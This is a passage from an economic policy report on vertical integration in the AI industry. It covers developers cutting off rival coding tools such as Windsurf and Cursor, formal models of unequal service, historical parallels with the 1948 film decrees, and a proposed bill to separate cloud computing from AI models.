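| Bundling | Users who stop looking for a separate product | What it could have charged for the extra product |
| Learning from customers' data | A quicker copy of a rival's best ideas | Customers who stop trusting it |

Slowing service is the hardest method to prove. In early 2026 developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in what people asked the model to do could have looked the same from outside.

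Prices can also be ambiguous, because a low price can save customers money while driving out rivals. Suppose a month of heavy use costs a developer $6 in computing, and running a coding tool costs another $7 per user. The developer sells its own tool for $20 and charges independent tool makers $15 for the computing. An independent with the same $7 running cost has total costs of $22, so it loses money if it matches the $20 price. But the developer makes $9 from each of the independent's users and only $7 from each of its own. It therefore gives up $2 on each user it wins from the independent, which makes sense only if it expects a later gain, such as higher prices once the independent has gone.

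Google puts answers from Gemini at the top of its search results, and Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. People get these features without choosing them, which is convenient for them but makes it harder for rivals to sell a separate chatbot. However, bundling doesn't always win users. Microsoft has 450 million paid seats for its office software, but its Copilot assistant's share of paid AI users still fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, according to figures Besanson collects.

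A developer can learn from its customers by seeing which of them use its models most. Ramzanali and Rajan recount that Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, called competing with customers a "delicate question for all of the labs." They also worry about smaller ties, such as the investment by OpenAI's start-up fund in Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. The investment gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups that use its models.

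### When it pays to lose a customer

Shutting out a rival pays only if the company earns more from the users it wins than it loses in sales to the rival. Suppose a developer earns $10 a month from each of an independent tool's 1,000 users, and $30 from each user of its own tool. Cutting off the independent tool costs the developer $10,000 a month. If 400 of those users switch to the developer's tool, it earns $12,000 from them and comes out $2,000 ahead, but if fewer than a third switch, it loses money.

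How many users move to the developer's tool depends mostly on the independent's alternatives. If the independent can quickly switch to another good model, most users will stay. In that case, giving it slightly worse service can be profitable when refusing to supply it wouldn't be, because the independent may not notice and so not look for another supplier. If 50 users give up on the slower tool and 20 of them choose the developer's, the developer loses $500 and gains $600.

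When computing power is scarce, a developer that turns a rival away can sell that capacity to another customer, so the refusal costs it very little. Shutting out rivals is therefore more likely to be profitable during a shortage, which AI companies have faced for years.

### Would a developer give its rivals worse service?

Besanson models this trade-off formally for inference, the running of trained models to answer requests. One developer owns an AI model and an app, and several identical companies can build competing apps on the same model. The quality of each app depends partly on how fast and reliable the model is and partly on the app maker's own work. The developer first sets the access fee and the quality of service for its own app and for the others. The other companies see these terms and decide whether to enter. The developer and the entrants then choose their effort and prices,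 and customers pick an app.

The developer gives its own app better service than its rivals' when

a × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × e ÷ q

where the letters mean:

- a: how much of an app's quality comes from the model service, from 0 to 1
- m: the developer's profit margin on its own app
- S: the market share of the developer's app
- s: the market share of each rival app
- p: the fee each rival pays for access
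- r: the chance that a rival enters
- e: how strongly entry depends on the quality of service
- q: the quality of service that rivals get

The left side is what the developer earns by making its own app better and its rivals' apps worse. The right side is the fees it loses when worse service drives some rivals away. The gap in service is larger when the developer's app is very profitable, and smaller when access fees are high or rivals leave easily. Regulators who only forced access fees down would give the developer more reason to serve rivals badly, because it would lose less from each rival that left.

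A gap doesn't necessarily mean sabotage, because most of the left side is the developer's ordinary gain from improving its own product. If the developer has half the market and twenty rivals share the rest, only about 5% of the left side comes from making rivals' products worse.

Besanson applies the model to four companies and scores the gap in service from 0 to 1, calling the figures illustrations rather than estimates. Google's gap is the largest at 0.27, OpenAI's is 0.20, and Anthropic's is about 0.02 in its consumer business, because Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses and API customers. Anthropic's coding tools are a bigger worry because Claude Code competes with tools built on Anthropic's API.

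The caution is justified, because the paper's published values don't produce these numbers. For Google, a is 0.8, m is 0.4 and there are twenty rivals, so the left side can't be more than 0.084 whatever the market shares are. The gap is the left side minus the right side, divided by a cost figure that Besanson sets at 1, so it must be below 0.084 too. In fact the condition fails, because the model's equations keep q below 0.2, which makes the right side more than twice as large as the left. With these values the formula predicts that Google would serve its rivals better than itself. The basic mechanism still makes sense, but the ranking of companies comes from judgement, as does Besanson's estimate that unequal treatment costs people $35 billion to $95 billion a year.

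If changing supplier is expensive, a developer can treat independent app makers well at first, then worsen the service to just short of the point where they would leave. A developer can also reserve its best model for chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at cybersecurity, to about twelve partners. These included Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic wasn't simply shutting out its competitors.

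Besanson recommends rules on conduct, mainly a duty to give outsiders nearly the same service a company gives itself. It treats separation as a last resort because splitting the layers would destroy the savings from running them together. The rules should allow a small difference in service, since demanding exact equality could discourage companies from building data centres.

This preference for conduct rules over separation doesn't come from the equations. The baseline assumes that running both layers saves nothing. Each rival pays a fixed access fee, which doesn't raise its cost per sale, so integration has no double mark-up to remove. The model therefore leaves out the main arguments for integration. It also leaves out competition between developers, which Besanson reduces to a single number, e. And it assumes app makers can see how good the service is before they enter, although Besanson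 says unequal service is hard to observe.

### The cost of being tied to one model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study how integration affects the work of adapting an AI model to a particular job, such as writing instructions for it, connecting it to a customer's data and testing the results. Their economic model has one developer, one app maker and two periods, and a newcomer offers a competing AI model in the second period. The more the app maker uses the developer's model, the cheaper it becomes to keep adapting it. The strength of this learning effect is k.

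If the model developer and the app maker are separate companies, the developer charges a fee for each use. The app maker keeps less of what it earns, so it puts less work into the app, but it can later switch to a newcomer's model. If the two companies merge, the fee disappears and the app gets more work at the start, but the merged company has to stay with its own model, even if the newcomer's is cheaper to adapt.

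The table applies their formulas to the values from one of their examples. In this example, the separate app maker switches to the newcomer in the second period, and its results don't depend on k.

| | Separate | Merged, no learning (k = 0) | Merged, k = 0.15 | Merged, k = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the app, period 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Work on the app, period 2 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
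| Joint profit of developer and app maker | 43.4 | 31.3 | 45.9 | 49.8 |
| Benefit to users | 103.8 | 39.1 | 92.9 | 113.0 |

Without learning, the merger hurts everybody in the table. With strong learning, the companies and their users both gain. The middle case, k = 0.15, matters most for regulators. There the companies earn more by merging but their users lose, so two companies wanting to merge doesn't show that customers will benefit.

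Xu and colleagues also consider a merged company that uses the newcomer's model for some of its work. In their analysis, this merger is less harmful or more useful than one in which the company uses only its own model. Companies that own models often use other companies' models too. Microsoft, for example, added Claude to its Copilot office assistant in March 2026.

The model has only one app maker, so it can't show a developer shutting out competing apps. It also assumes that the two AI models are about equally capable before anyone adapts them. In reality, a company that ties itself to one AI model could find a year later that a rival developer's model is much better, and this could cost it more than it saved on adaptation.

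Helping independent app makers doesn't automatically help customers either. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analyze a theoretical market where two companies adapt the same developer's AI model. In this market, policies that increase price competition reduce what the companies earn from each sale, so they have less reason to improve their products. Such policies help customers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that increase competition on quality always help them.

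### What happened to Windsurf

Windsurf started in 2021 by making computer chips run more efficiently, then moved into AI coding tools. By April 2025 its annualized revenue was $100 million. Customers could choose among models from several developers, and Claude was one of the models it recommended. In early May, reports emerged of a $3 billion sale to OpenAI.

About a month later, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought directly for three Claude models. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude. Windsurf bought as much Claude capacity as it could from other suppliers, removed free users' direct access to Claude and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by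 a quarter. Customers with their own Anthropic accounts could still use Claude in Windsurf. Some frustrated users left for other tools.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said the main one was Windsurf's reported sale to OpenAI, because Anthropic wanted to keep its models for lasting partners. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic still had to run requests from Windsurf users who brought their own accounts. But it meant Anthropic lost less revenue by cutting access, since it could sell the capacity to other customers.

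Anthropic also had Claude Code to promote, and people naturally suspected that this was the real reason. Later events make that less likely. On 11 July the press reported that OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes this partly to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues and paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company.

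On 16 July Windsurf announced that all its paying users could directly access Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than those it had lost. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) described the two companies as "friends again." Cognition also competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic would have had the same reason to keep refusing if it had mainly wanted to protect its own tool. Anthropic seems to have been truthful when it said it didn't want to supply OpenAI. But that was still a refusal to supply a rival, and it hurt customers who had no part in the dispute.

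Windsurf lost direct access to its most important models for about six weeks, and it also lost its chief executive and its independence. Nobody can say how much of this Anthropic caused, because the OpenAI deal collapsed for other reasons. The business survived under Cognition, which was worth $48 billion by September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026). Cognition's annualized revenue was nearly $900 million, although most of its growth may have come from Devin rather than Windsurf.

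### Later fights over coding tools

In January 2026 Anthropic limited how xAI, a competitor, could use Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper, because Anthropic blocked a customer of its own customer, Cursor.

A larger dispute concerned people who used their Claude subscriptions in other companies' tools. A subscription costs much less than paying for the same heavy use through the API. In early 2026 many people connected theirs to OpenClaw, a program that works through tasks without supervision, and left it running day and night. Anthropic first blocked several outside tools, then changed its terms in February and announced a wider ban in April. It said the tools put an "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes an estimate that over 135,000 copies of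 OpenClaw were running at the time.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a separate allowance for automated use and withdrew it within two hours. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that use through outside apps would still count towards a subscriber's normal limits. But Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, got a warning in July from one outside tool, Pi, that Anthropic would bill its use separately, by the amount of text processed. The price may depend on how a tool connects. Anthropic also forbids developers to offer Claude subscription logins in their own products without its permission, and tells them to pay through the API.

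Anthropic's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A flat subscription works because most people use much less than the maximum, which isn't true of a program that runs around the clock. But Anthropic already limits how much each subscriber can use, and it could have tightened those limits for everyone, including Claude Code users. By treating outside tools differently, it gave its own tool a price advantage that competitors couldn't overcome by building a better product. Junaid preferred a competitor's interface but couldn't use his subscription with it.

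OpenAI then did to Cursor roughly what Anthropic had done to Windsurf. SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. It said this was the longest notice its contract allowed, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). OpenAI's start-up fund had been an early investor in Cursor.

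OpenAI had a better reason than hurting a competitor. SpaceX now owned both Cursor and Grok, xAI's model, so OpenAI could reasonably worry that requests sent through Cursor would help train Grok. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and OpenAI's terms forbid it for competing models. IDC (2026) reports that Elon Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of distillation.

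An integrated company can learn from its suppliers as well as its customers. A supplier that refuses to serve a customer for fear of being copied isn't necessarily trying to shut out a rival, but the two motives can be very hard to separate when the customer is both a rival and a suspected copier. OpenAI at least gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, while Windsurf got less than one week.

### Do rivals and open models keep developers honest?

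The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues in *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) that customers can go elsewhere. It counts at least 94 companies that have developed more than 250 foundation models since 2018, over half of them under open licences. If one supplier imposes bad terms, a customer can download an open model and run it on any cloud. CCIA concludes that governments should deal with particular abuses when they happen rather than ban integration in advance.

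Evidence from 2026 supports much of this. The OECD measured a fall of nearly 80% in quality-adjusted prices, which is hard to reconcile with developers exploiting their customers. Customers also switch quickly. xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a week on OpenRouter at their peak in late 2025, but Tunguz shows that this had fallen by 90% by April 2026. OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40%.

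Open-weight models limit what developers can charge for work that these models do well. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Constantin reports that some companies cut their coding bills by up to 97% with open-source tools. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes people running Claude Code on cheaper models, including OpenAI's, which separates Anthropic's app from its model without a regulator's help.

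The effect is weaker for customers who need the best models. Chinese open-weight models account for most of the activity on OpenRouter, but that activity is measured by the amount of text processed, and cheap models can process a lot of text for little money. Among businesses that pay for model APIs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 77% of usage in April 2026, according to figures Besanson uses. Claude Code alone had 54% of the market for AI programming tools. A bank or software company will pay much more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a free model that is slightly worse may not limit the price much.

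Open models also depend on companies continuing to release them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. People can keep using the models they have already downloaded, but a company can stop releasing better ones. Anyone who runs an open model also needs computing power, and often rents it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Open models therefore limit the power of model developers more than that of cloud companies.

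Competition between developers made the refusals less damaging but didn't prevent them. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, and OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor, while prices were falling and new models were appearing every few months. But Windsurf could offer Gemini within days, and Park (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Cursor Termination Turns Model Supply Into a Competitive Weapon* that Anthropic was already filling the gap at Cursor.

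A tool maker that doesn't want to rely on such luck can join a company with its own models, as Cursor did. SpaceX gave Cursor the Grok models and plenty of computing power, but OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor because it had joined SpaceX.

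## How far does the film record carry over to AI?

The best-known modern argument for separating tech companies hardly uses the film case. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that a dominant online platform shouldn't compete with the businesses that need it to reach customers. She mentions the Paramount decrees in two footnotes and lists them among the examples she doesn't examine. The examples she does examine come from railways, banking, television and telephones.

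Railways are a closer parallel to AI than film is, because a railway that saves its wagons for its own coal behaves much like a cloud company that saves its best chips for its own model. By 1900 six companies owned 90% of America's anthracite, a hard coal, and a few railways controlled the trade. Independent mines complained that the railways wouldn't give them enough wagons. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they produced or owned. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, use this law as their example when they propose separating cloud computing from models and apps.

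Opponents of break-ups have made more use of film. The Cato Institute calls the 1948 ruling a failure and quotes the economist Robert Crandall, who found it striking that the studios had to sell their cinemas just as television was taking over. Crandall had already studied nine antitrust cases in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) and found very little evidence that break-ups increased competition or lowered prices. His one exception was the 1984 break-up of the telephone company AT&T, and he thought a simple regulation would have worked as well there. But the AT&T settlement also required local phone companies to treat all long-distance companies equally, so it's hard to know how much the break-up itself achieved.

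*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) offers a third comparison, with the chip industry. Chip companies once designed and made their own chips, until design and manufacturing became separate businesses. The paper considers whether AI will go the same way, and treats the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design as a sign that it will. That seems backwards, because a cloud company that starts designing chips owns more layers than before. Splitting an industry into layers also doesn't guarantee competition within each one. The chip industry separated without a court order, but TSMC now dominates advanced packaging.

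| Feature | Film in 1948 | AI in 2026 | Case for separating AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | Eight companies acting together | Mostly companies acting alone, some with shares in one another | Weaker |
| Bottleneck | First-run cinemas | Chips, cloud capacity, default places on devices | Stronger for cloud and defaults than for models |
| Cost of one more customer | Almost nothing | Computing for every answer | Weaker |
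| Ease of division | Cinemas were separate buildings | Models and apps are hard to pull apart | Weaker, except for cloud |
| Substitutes | Television | Open models, which still need compute | Stronger for compute |
| Coverage | Named companies only | Foreign companies hard to reach | Weaker |

### A conspiracy, or companies acting alone?

Judge Hand separated the studios from their cinemas because integration had helped them run a conspiracy. When Judge Torres ended the decrees in 2020, she also described the case as one about a cartel of distributors. In AI, by contrast, Anthropic acted alone when it cut off Windsurf, as did OpenAI when it cut off Cursor, and other developers were willing to supply them.

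Crandall found only four or five cases in the history of the Sherman Act in which courts broke up a single company that hadn't gained its position through mergers or conspiracy. The film case is therefore a poor precedent for asking a court to break up Google for something Google did alone. The lack of precedent matters less if Congress passes a law, because Congress doesn't have to prove an offence first.

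The closest parallel in AI to the studios' joint ownership of cinemas is the shares that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia hold in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The courts ended that joint ownership before deciding whether each studio must sell the cinemas it owned alone. A regulator who followed the film case closely would therefore start with the AI shareholdings and turn to Google's ownership of its data centres later. But the studios ran some of their shared cinemas as a single business, whereas Anthropic's big partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

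Companies can also cooperate without an agreement, by matching one another's terms. Besanson raises the possibility that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could match one another on the quality of service they give business customers, but leaves the question for future work.

### What rivals couldn't do without

Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, worries that companies strong in chips, cloud computing or operating systems will take over AI by cutting rivals off from inputs or customers. Both happened in the film case, where independent cinemas couldn't get new films and independent film-makers couldn't get into the best cinemas.

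A coding tool that loses access to a model is in roughly the same position as an independent cinema, but it has better alternatives. Windsurf could switch to promoting another developer's model, whereas a cinema owner in 1940 gained little by changing distributors. Khan would separate a company only if its customers had no real substitute and its dominance was likely to last. Developers selling models through an API don't currently meet those conditions.

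A small chatbot company is more like the independent film-maker. Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses Search, as Paramount could put its films in the best cinema in Chicago. But a 1940s cinema had one screen, so showing one film meant turning another away, while a phone has room for several chatbots. Even so, a chatbot that is the default on a phone or search page can attract people who would never have looked for an alternative.

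Cloud capacity is a stronger candidate for separation, especially during a shortage. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that competing models may all depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. Similarly, the number of independent film producers grew before the ruling, while the same few companies still controlled most of the best cinemas. Tech Policy Press' *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them* argues that it is virtually impossible for a start-up to build and distribute an AI product without Big Tech's help.

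A developer can rely on a supplier without being shut out by it, though. Anthropic rents machines from three of its competitors. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks such partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which the big companies supply money and computing power and the developers supply the models. The evidence so far is compatible with his view for large developers, but we can infer much less from it about small ones, which have less to offer a cloud company.

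The tightest bottlenecks are in making chips, and separating AI developers from compute and distribution wouldn't ease them, since TSMC and ASML don't sell rival models. Akimitsu adds that the main danger there is losing the supply altogether, because each part is such a small share of the final cost that a price rise would barely matter.

### The cost of one more answer

A cinema with empty seats can admit another customer for almost nothing, but an AI company uses computing power every time someone asks a question. The way film companies kept the double mark-up small works badly when each sale has a substantial cost, so separation is more expensive in AI.

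Film distributors usually took a percentage of the cinema's receipts, as app stores now do with in-app payments. The table reuses the earlier cinema example, with a 30% share for the second company, and changes only the cost of serving each customer.

| Cost of serving one customer | One owner: price and sales | Two companies: price and sales | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 50 cents, 50 sales | 50 cents, 50 sales | None |
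| 20 cents | 60 cents, 40 sales | about 64 cents, 36 sales | 11% |
| 50 cents | 75 cents, 25 sales | about 86 cents, 14 sales | 43% |

A film is close to the top row, and an AI product that needs a lot of computing could be near the bottom one. Charging by the amount of text processed, as developers do on their APIs, brings back the ordinary wholesale mark-up. Khan accepts that separation can raise prices in this way, but thinks more innovation by independent companies might make up for it. Her article is mainly about online platforms that can serve an extra user very cheaply, so AI customers would probably have more to lose from separation than the users of those platforms.

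The loss may still be modest. A company that faces strong competition can't charge a large mark-up, and the quality-adjusted price of models has been falling quickly. Long contracts also limit the loss. Anthropic must pay Amazon a fixed minimum, so using more machines doesn't raise its bill until it reaches that minimum. But when machines are scarce, Anthropic still has a reason to charge for each hour, because another customer would pay for that hour.

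### Where would the cut go?

Splitting a studio from its cinemas was slow but conceptually simple, because each cinema was a separate building with its own staff and accounts. The boundaries are less clear in AI, where the same data centre can be used to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the engineers who improve a model may also work on the app that uses it.

How hard this makes separation depends on which layers the law separates. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing power, so a model developer can work without owning a cloud business. Barnett argues against intervention, but his account of specialised partners also suggests that the two businesses can be owned separately. He could reply that this works only because of shareholdings and long contracts, which a strict separation might forbid. Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies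 keep chips and cloud together if regulators thought that worked better.

Separating models from apps would be much harder. ChatGPT searches the web, stores information about its users and runs programs, and it isn't obvious which of these functions belong to the model.

American telephone regulators had a similar problem, as Khan describes. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let large phone companies process data only through a separate subsidiary, because it feared they would use their lines to squash competitors. But some services both carried and processed data, and the FCC couldn't decide how to classify them. In 1980 it replaced the distinction with one between "basic" and "enhanced" services. By 1986 it had decided that separation was depriving the public of too much efficiency and innovation, and it moved to rules on equal access. A federal appeals court twice objected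 that the FCC hadn't explained the change properly. Given this history, a boundary between an AI model and its app could need redrawing every year or two.

### What could play television's part?

Television let people watch at home, which reduced the power of cinema owners. Open-weight models are a partial equivalent in AI, because they replace the developer's model but not the rented data centre. A good model that ran on an ordinary laptop or phone would be closer to television. It would weaken the cloud companies too, though Apple and Google would still control most phones.

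If no such substitute arrives, the case for acting on compute is stronger than the case for separating the studios was, because the problem won't solve itself. If one arrives soon, a separation could cause years of disruption for little benefit. Judges in 1949 couldn't have known how quickly television would spread, and nobody designing a rule for AI can know whether or when a substitute will arrive. Khan proposes reviewing any separation every two or three years, whereas the film decrees lasted about seventy.

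A substitute can also become the next bottleneck. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes how the television networks, which the film decrees did not cover, grew more powerful and copied the studios' integrated model. By the 1960s ABC, CBS and NBC controlled which programmes most Americans could watch, and they made many themselves. In 1970 the FCC barred them from owning a stake in independent producers' programmes and from selling reruns to other stations. The Hollywood studios, which had lost their own cinemas, lobbied to keep these rules. The FCC dropped them in 1995, after cable, satellite and video recorders gave viewers more choice.

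Streaming revived the same argument. CDE, a group that commented on the plan to end the film decrees, thought new technology might increase the old concern because power was moving to new distributors.

### Who would go free?

The film decrees covered only the companies that the government had sued, so television networks and new cinema chains escaped them. The new chains could build wherever they liked in the suburbs, while the chains that the break-up created faced restrictions on expanding.

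A court order against one AI company would have the same weakness. If a judge made Google sell its cloud business, Microsoft and Amazon could keep theirs. Congress could fix this by passing a law for every company above a certain size, but it would have much less power over foreign ones. Alibaba, for example, makes the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business in China. The United States could restrict Alibaba's sales to Americans, but it couldn't realistically make the company split up, and people could still download the Qwen models it has already released. If integration makes AI cheaper or better, splitting up only American companies would give that advantage to their foreign competitors, which was hardly a worry for film in 1948.

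### What cinemas can't tell us

The film record provides no evidence about safety, because studios had no equivalent of the months of testing that check whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. We therefore can't infer from the fall in the number of films after the break-up whether separated AI companies would spend less on testing, or release models sooner because they had closer rivals.

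The film record offers only a little evidence about concentrated power. The studios had some influence over what Americans could see, through their self-censorship code, but even a company that controlled every cinema in the country would have controlled only cinemas. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* calls history a limited guide because AI is a general-purpose technology that will shape many markets at once. A developer far ahead of its rivals could use the same model to write software, design weapons and advise governments.

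## What do the separation proposals require, and whom would they miss?

People who want to separate AI companies often rely on Khan's 2019 article, which gives six reasons for keeping a platform out of the businesses that depend on it. Separation removes a conflict of interest, because a company with no app of its own has none to favour over its customers' apps. It stops a company from using its profits in one market to take over another. It makes an industry more resilient, since trouble in one business is less likely to spread. It protects diversity, which was the aim of the old rules on television networks. It keeps private power from building up in a few hands. Finally, it is easy to administer.

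Railways and banks are the main American precedents. Congress stopped railways from carrying most of their own goods in 1906, and later restricted their ownership of steamboat and trucking companies. Since 1863 federal law has limited national banks to the business of banking, so a bank can't own a shop and refuse loans to the shop's competitors. In 1933 Congress separated ordinary banks from investment banks, although it repealed much of that separation in 1999.

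### A draft law for the cloud

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) is the most detailed proposal and includes the text of a bill. Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, and also co-wrote the AI neutrality proposal. His bill would bar any company that rents out computing power from owning a business that makes, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished online software. Companies would have twelve months to comply, compared with the three years film studios got under the 1950 decree.

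Cloud companies rent out bare machines and storage, called infrastructure, and sell platform services, the tools customers use to build and run their own programs on those machines. The bill keeps these two together and separates them from everything built on top. Ramzanali cites the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, for the view that separating infrastructure from platforms isn't feasible today.

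The bill closes some obvious loopholes. A parent company counts as a cloud provider if it owns one, so Amazon couldn't comply by moving AWS into a subsidiary. Owning 25% of a company's shares, or a right to 25% of its profits, counts as control. A smaller stake also counts if it gives the holder competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. Nobody could be a director, employee or contractor of both halves at once, because they might pass on information. Federal agencies and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the bill. Anyone who lost money through a breach could also sue, for three times the loss.

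Ramzanali deliberately leaves out in-house compute, the data centres that a company runs only for itself. Companies of all sizes still have their own computers, and he doesn't think this distorts the market enough to need a law. Excluding in-house compute also makes the bill easier to enforce. He acknowledges that a developer like Meta, which builds its own AI data centres, could therefore stay integrated.

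### Who would have to sell what

This table applies the bill to the eight companies whose holdings appeared earlier, assuming that a company with a large cloud business would sell it and keep the rest.

| Company | What it would give up | What it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS | Nova, Alexa, its shops, its shares in AI developers |
| Microsoft | Azure | Phi, Windows, Office, its shares in AI developers |
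| Google | Its cloud rental business | Gemini, Search, Android, data centres for its own use |
| SpaceX | Renting out its supercomputers, or else Grok and Cursor | Its supercomputers, for its own use |
| Nvidia | Any cloud business and any influential stake in CoreWeave, or else Nemotron | Its chips |
| OpenAI | Any influential stake in a cloud company | GPT, ChatGPT, its chip |
| Meta | Nothing, if it rents out no machines | Everything |
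| Anthropic | Nothing | Everything |

The bill covers any business that "utilizes" an AI model, which would include Amazon's shops. Amazon could in theory keep AWS and sell everything else, but selling AWS would be much simpler. The bill has no minimum size. Oracle rents out data centres and sells business software, so it would have to split up even though it doesn't train frontier models.

The bill would leave most of Google's integration in place. Google would have to sell its cloud business, which had more than $40 billion in yearly revenue at the time of Ramzanali's paper, but it could keep everything else. It would also have some say over which machines went with the business. During a shortage, Google would want to keep the newest machines, and nothing in the bill would stop it. The order against Paramount, by contrast, set a minimum number of cinemas the company had to give up.

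Anthropic would probably gain the most, because after the split its main cloud suppliers would have no model of their own to favour. They would still be large companies with a lot of power over price.

The wording could also hurt developers like Anthropic. Read literally, it would stop a cloud company from selling any AI models, including other companies' models. An independent AWS couldn't offer Claude or GPT through its marketplace, where OpenAI has only recently started selling. A court might decide that such a marketplace was a platform service and allow it. Congress could avoid the problem by banning cloud companies from owning models but letting them resell other companies' models.

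### A reason to stop renting

The exemption for in-house compute gives some companies a reason to stop renting out machines. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year from its AI products and $2 billion from renting out spare machines. The bill would make it choose between the two businesses, and it would keep the products. If it could earn $1.5 billion a year by using the spare machines itself, ending the rentals would cost it only $0.5 billion a year. Its rental customers would have to look elsewhere, and during a shortage they might pay much more or find no machines.

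A company that depends on renting out compute would sell that business rather than close it. Amazon would do this with AWS, which earned about 60% of the company's operating income in the year to March 2025. The exemption is therefore most likely to reduce supply when renting is a sideline or when a company hasn't started renting yet. Meta, for example, would have a strong reason never to rent out its spare capacity.

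SpaceX is the hardest case, because it rents machines to Anthropic and also owns Grok and Cursor. If the bill made it choose between these businesses, it could end Anthropic's contract and use the machines for Grok, and Anthropic would lose a large supplier. But the bill might not apply to the contract, because it uses a government definition of cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of machines. A whole supercomputer leased to one customer may not fit that definition, in which case Anthropic would keep relying on a competitor.

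Congress could remove the exemption for very large data centres. The separation rules would then cover Meta and the rest of Google, but they would also stop Anthropic from building its own data centres to depend less on its rivals. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and national security, notes that developers can free themselves from the cloud companies by building their own computing infrastructure, but only the richest can afford to. Meta spent about $27 billion on data centres in 2024. The exemption therefore preserves this option mostly for the companies that least need it.

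### Other places to cut

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate much the same businesses as the Vanderbilt bill. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible separations without choosing one. Congress could keep cloud companies out of models, or make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses. It could also keep model developers out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in model developers.

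These options affect different companies. Keeping model developers out of other AI markets would hit OpenAI hardest, since it would have to separate GPT from ChatGPT. Anthropic would have to separate Claude from Claude Code. Stopping chip designers from investing in model developers would force Nvidia to sell its shares in both companies. The rule could also apply to Google and Amazon, which design chips and own shares in Anthropic. Selling shares is much less disruptive than breaking up a company, and closer to the film courts' first step.

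The Open Markets Institute's worries about the cloud go beyond AI. Ramzanali cites its account that Amazon reportedly refused to carry HBO Max on Fire TV, its television device, until WarnerMedia extended its AWS contract. Selling AWS would end that kind of pressure, because Fire TV's owner would no longer have a cloud business to promote.

But some problems don't involve the cloud. Besides computing power, CSET identifies data, access to models and distribution as ways a large company can put a small one at a disadvantage. Microsoft raised the price of its Bing search data shortly after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. DuckDuckGo, a rival search company that bought the data, was about to launch its own AI search product. Selling Azure wouldn't have prevented this, since Microsoft would still have owned Bing.

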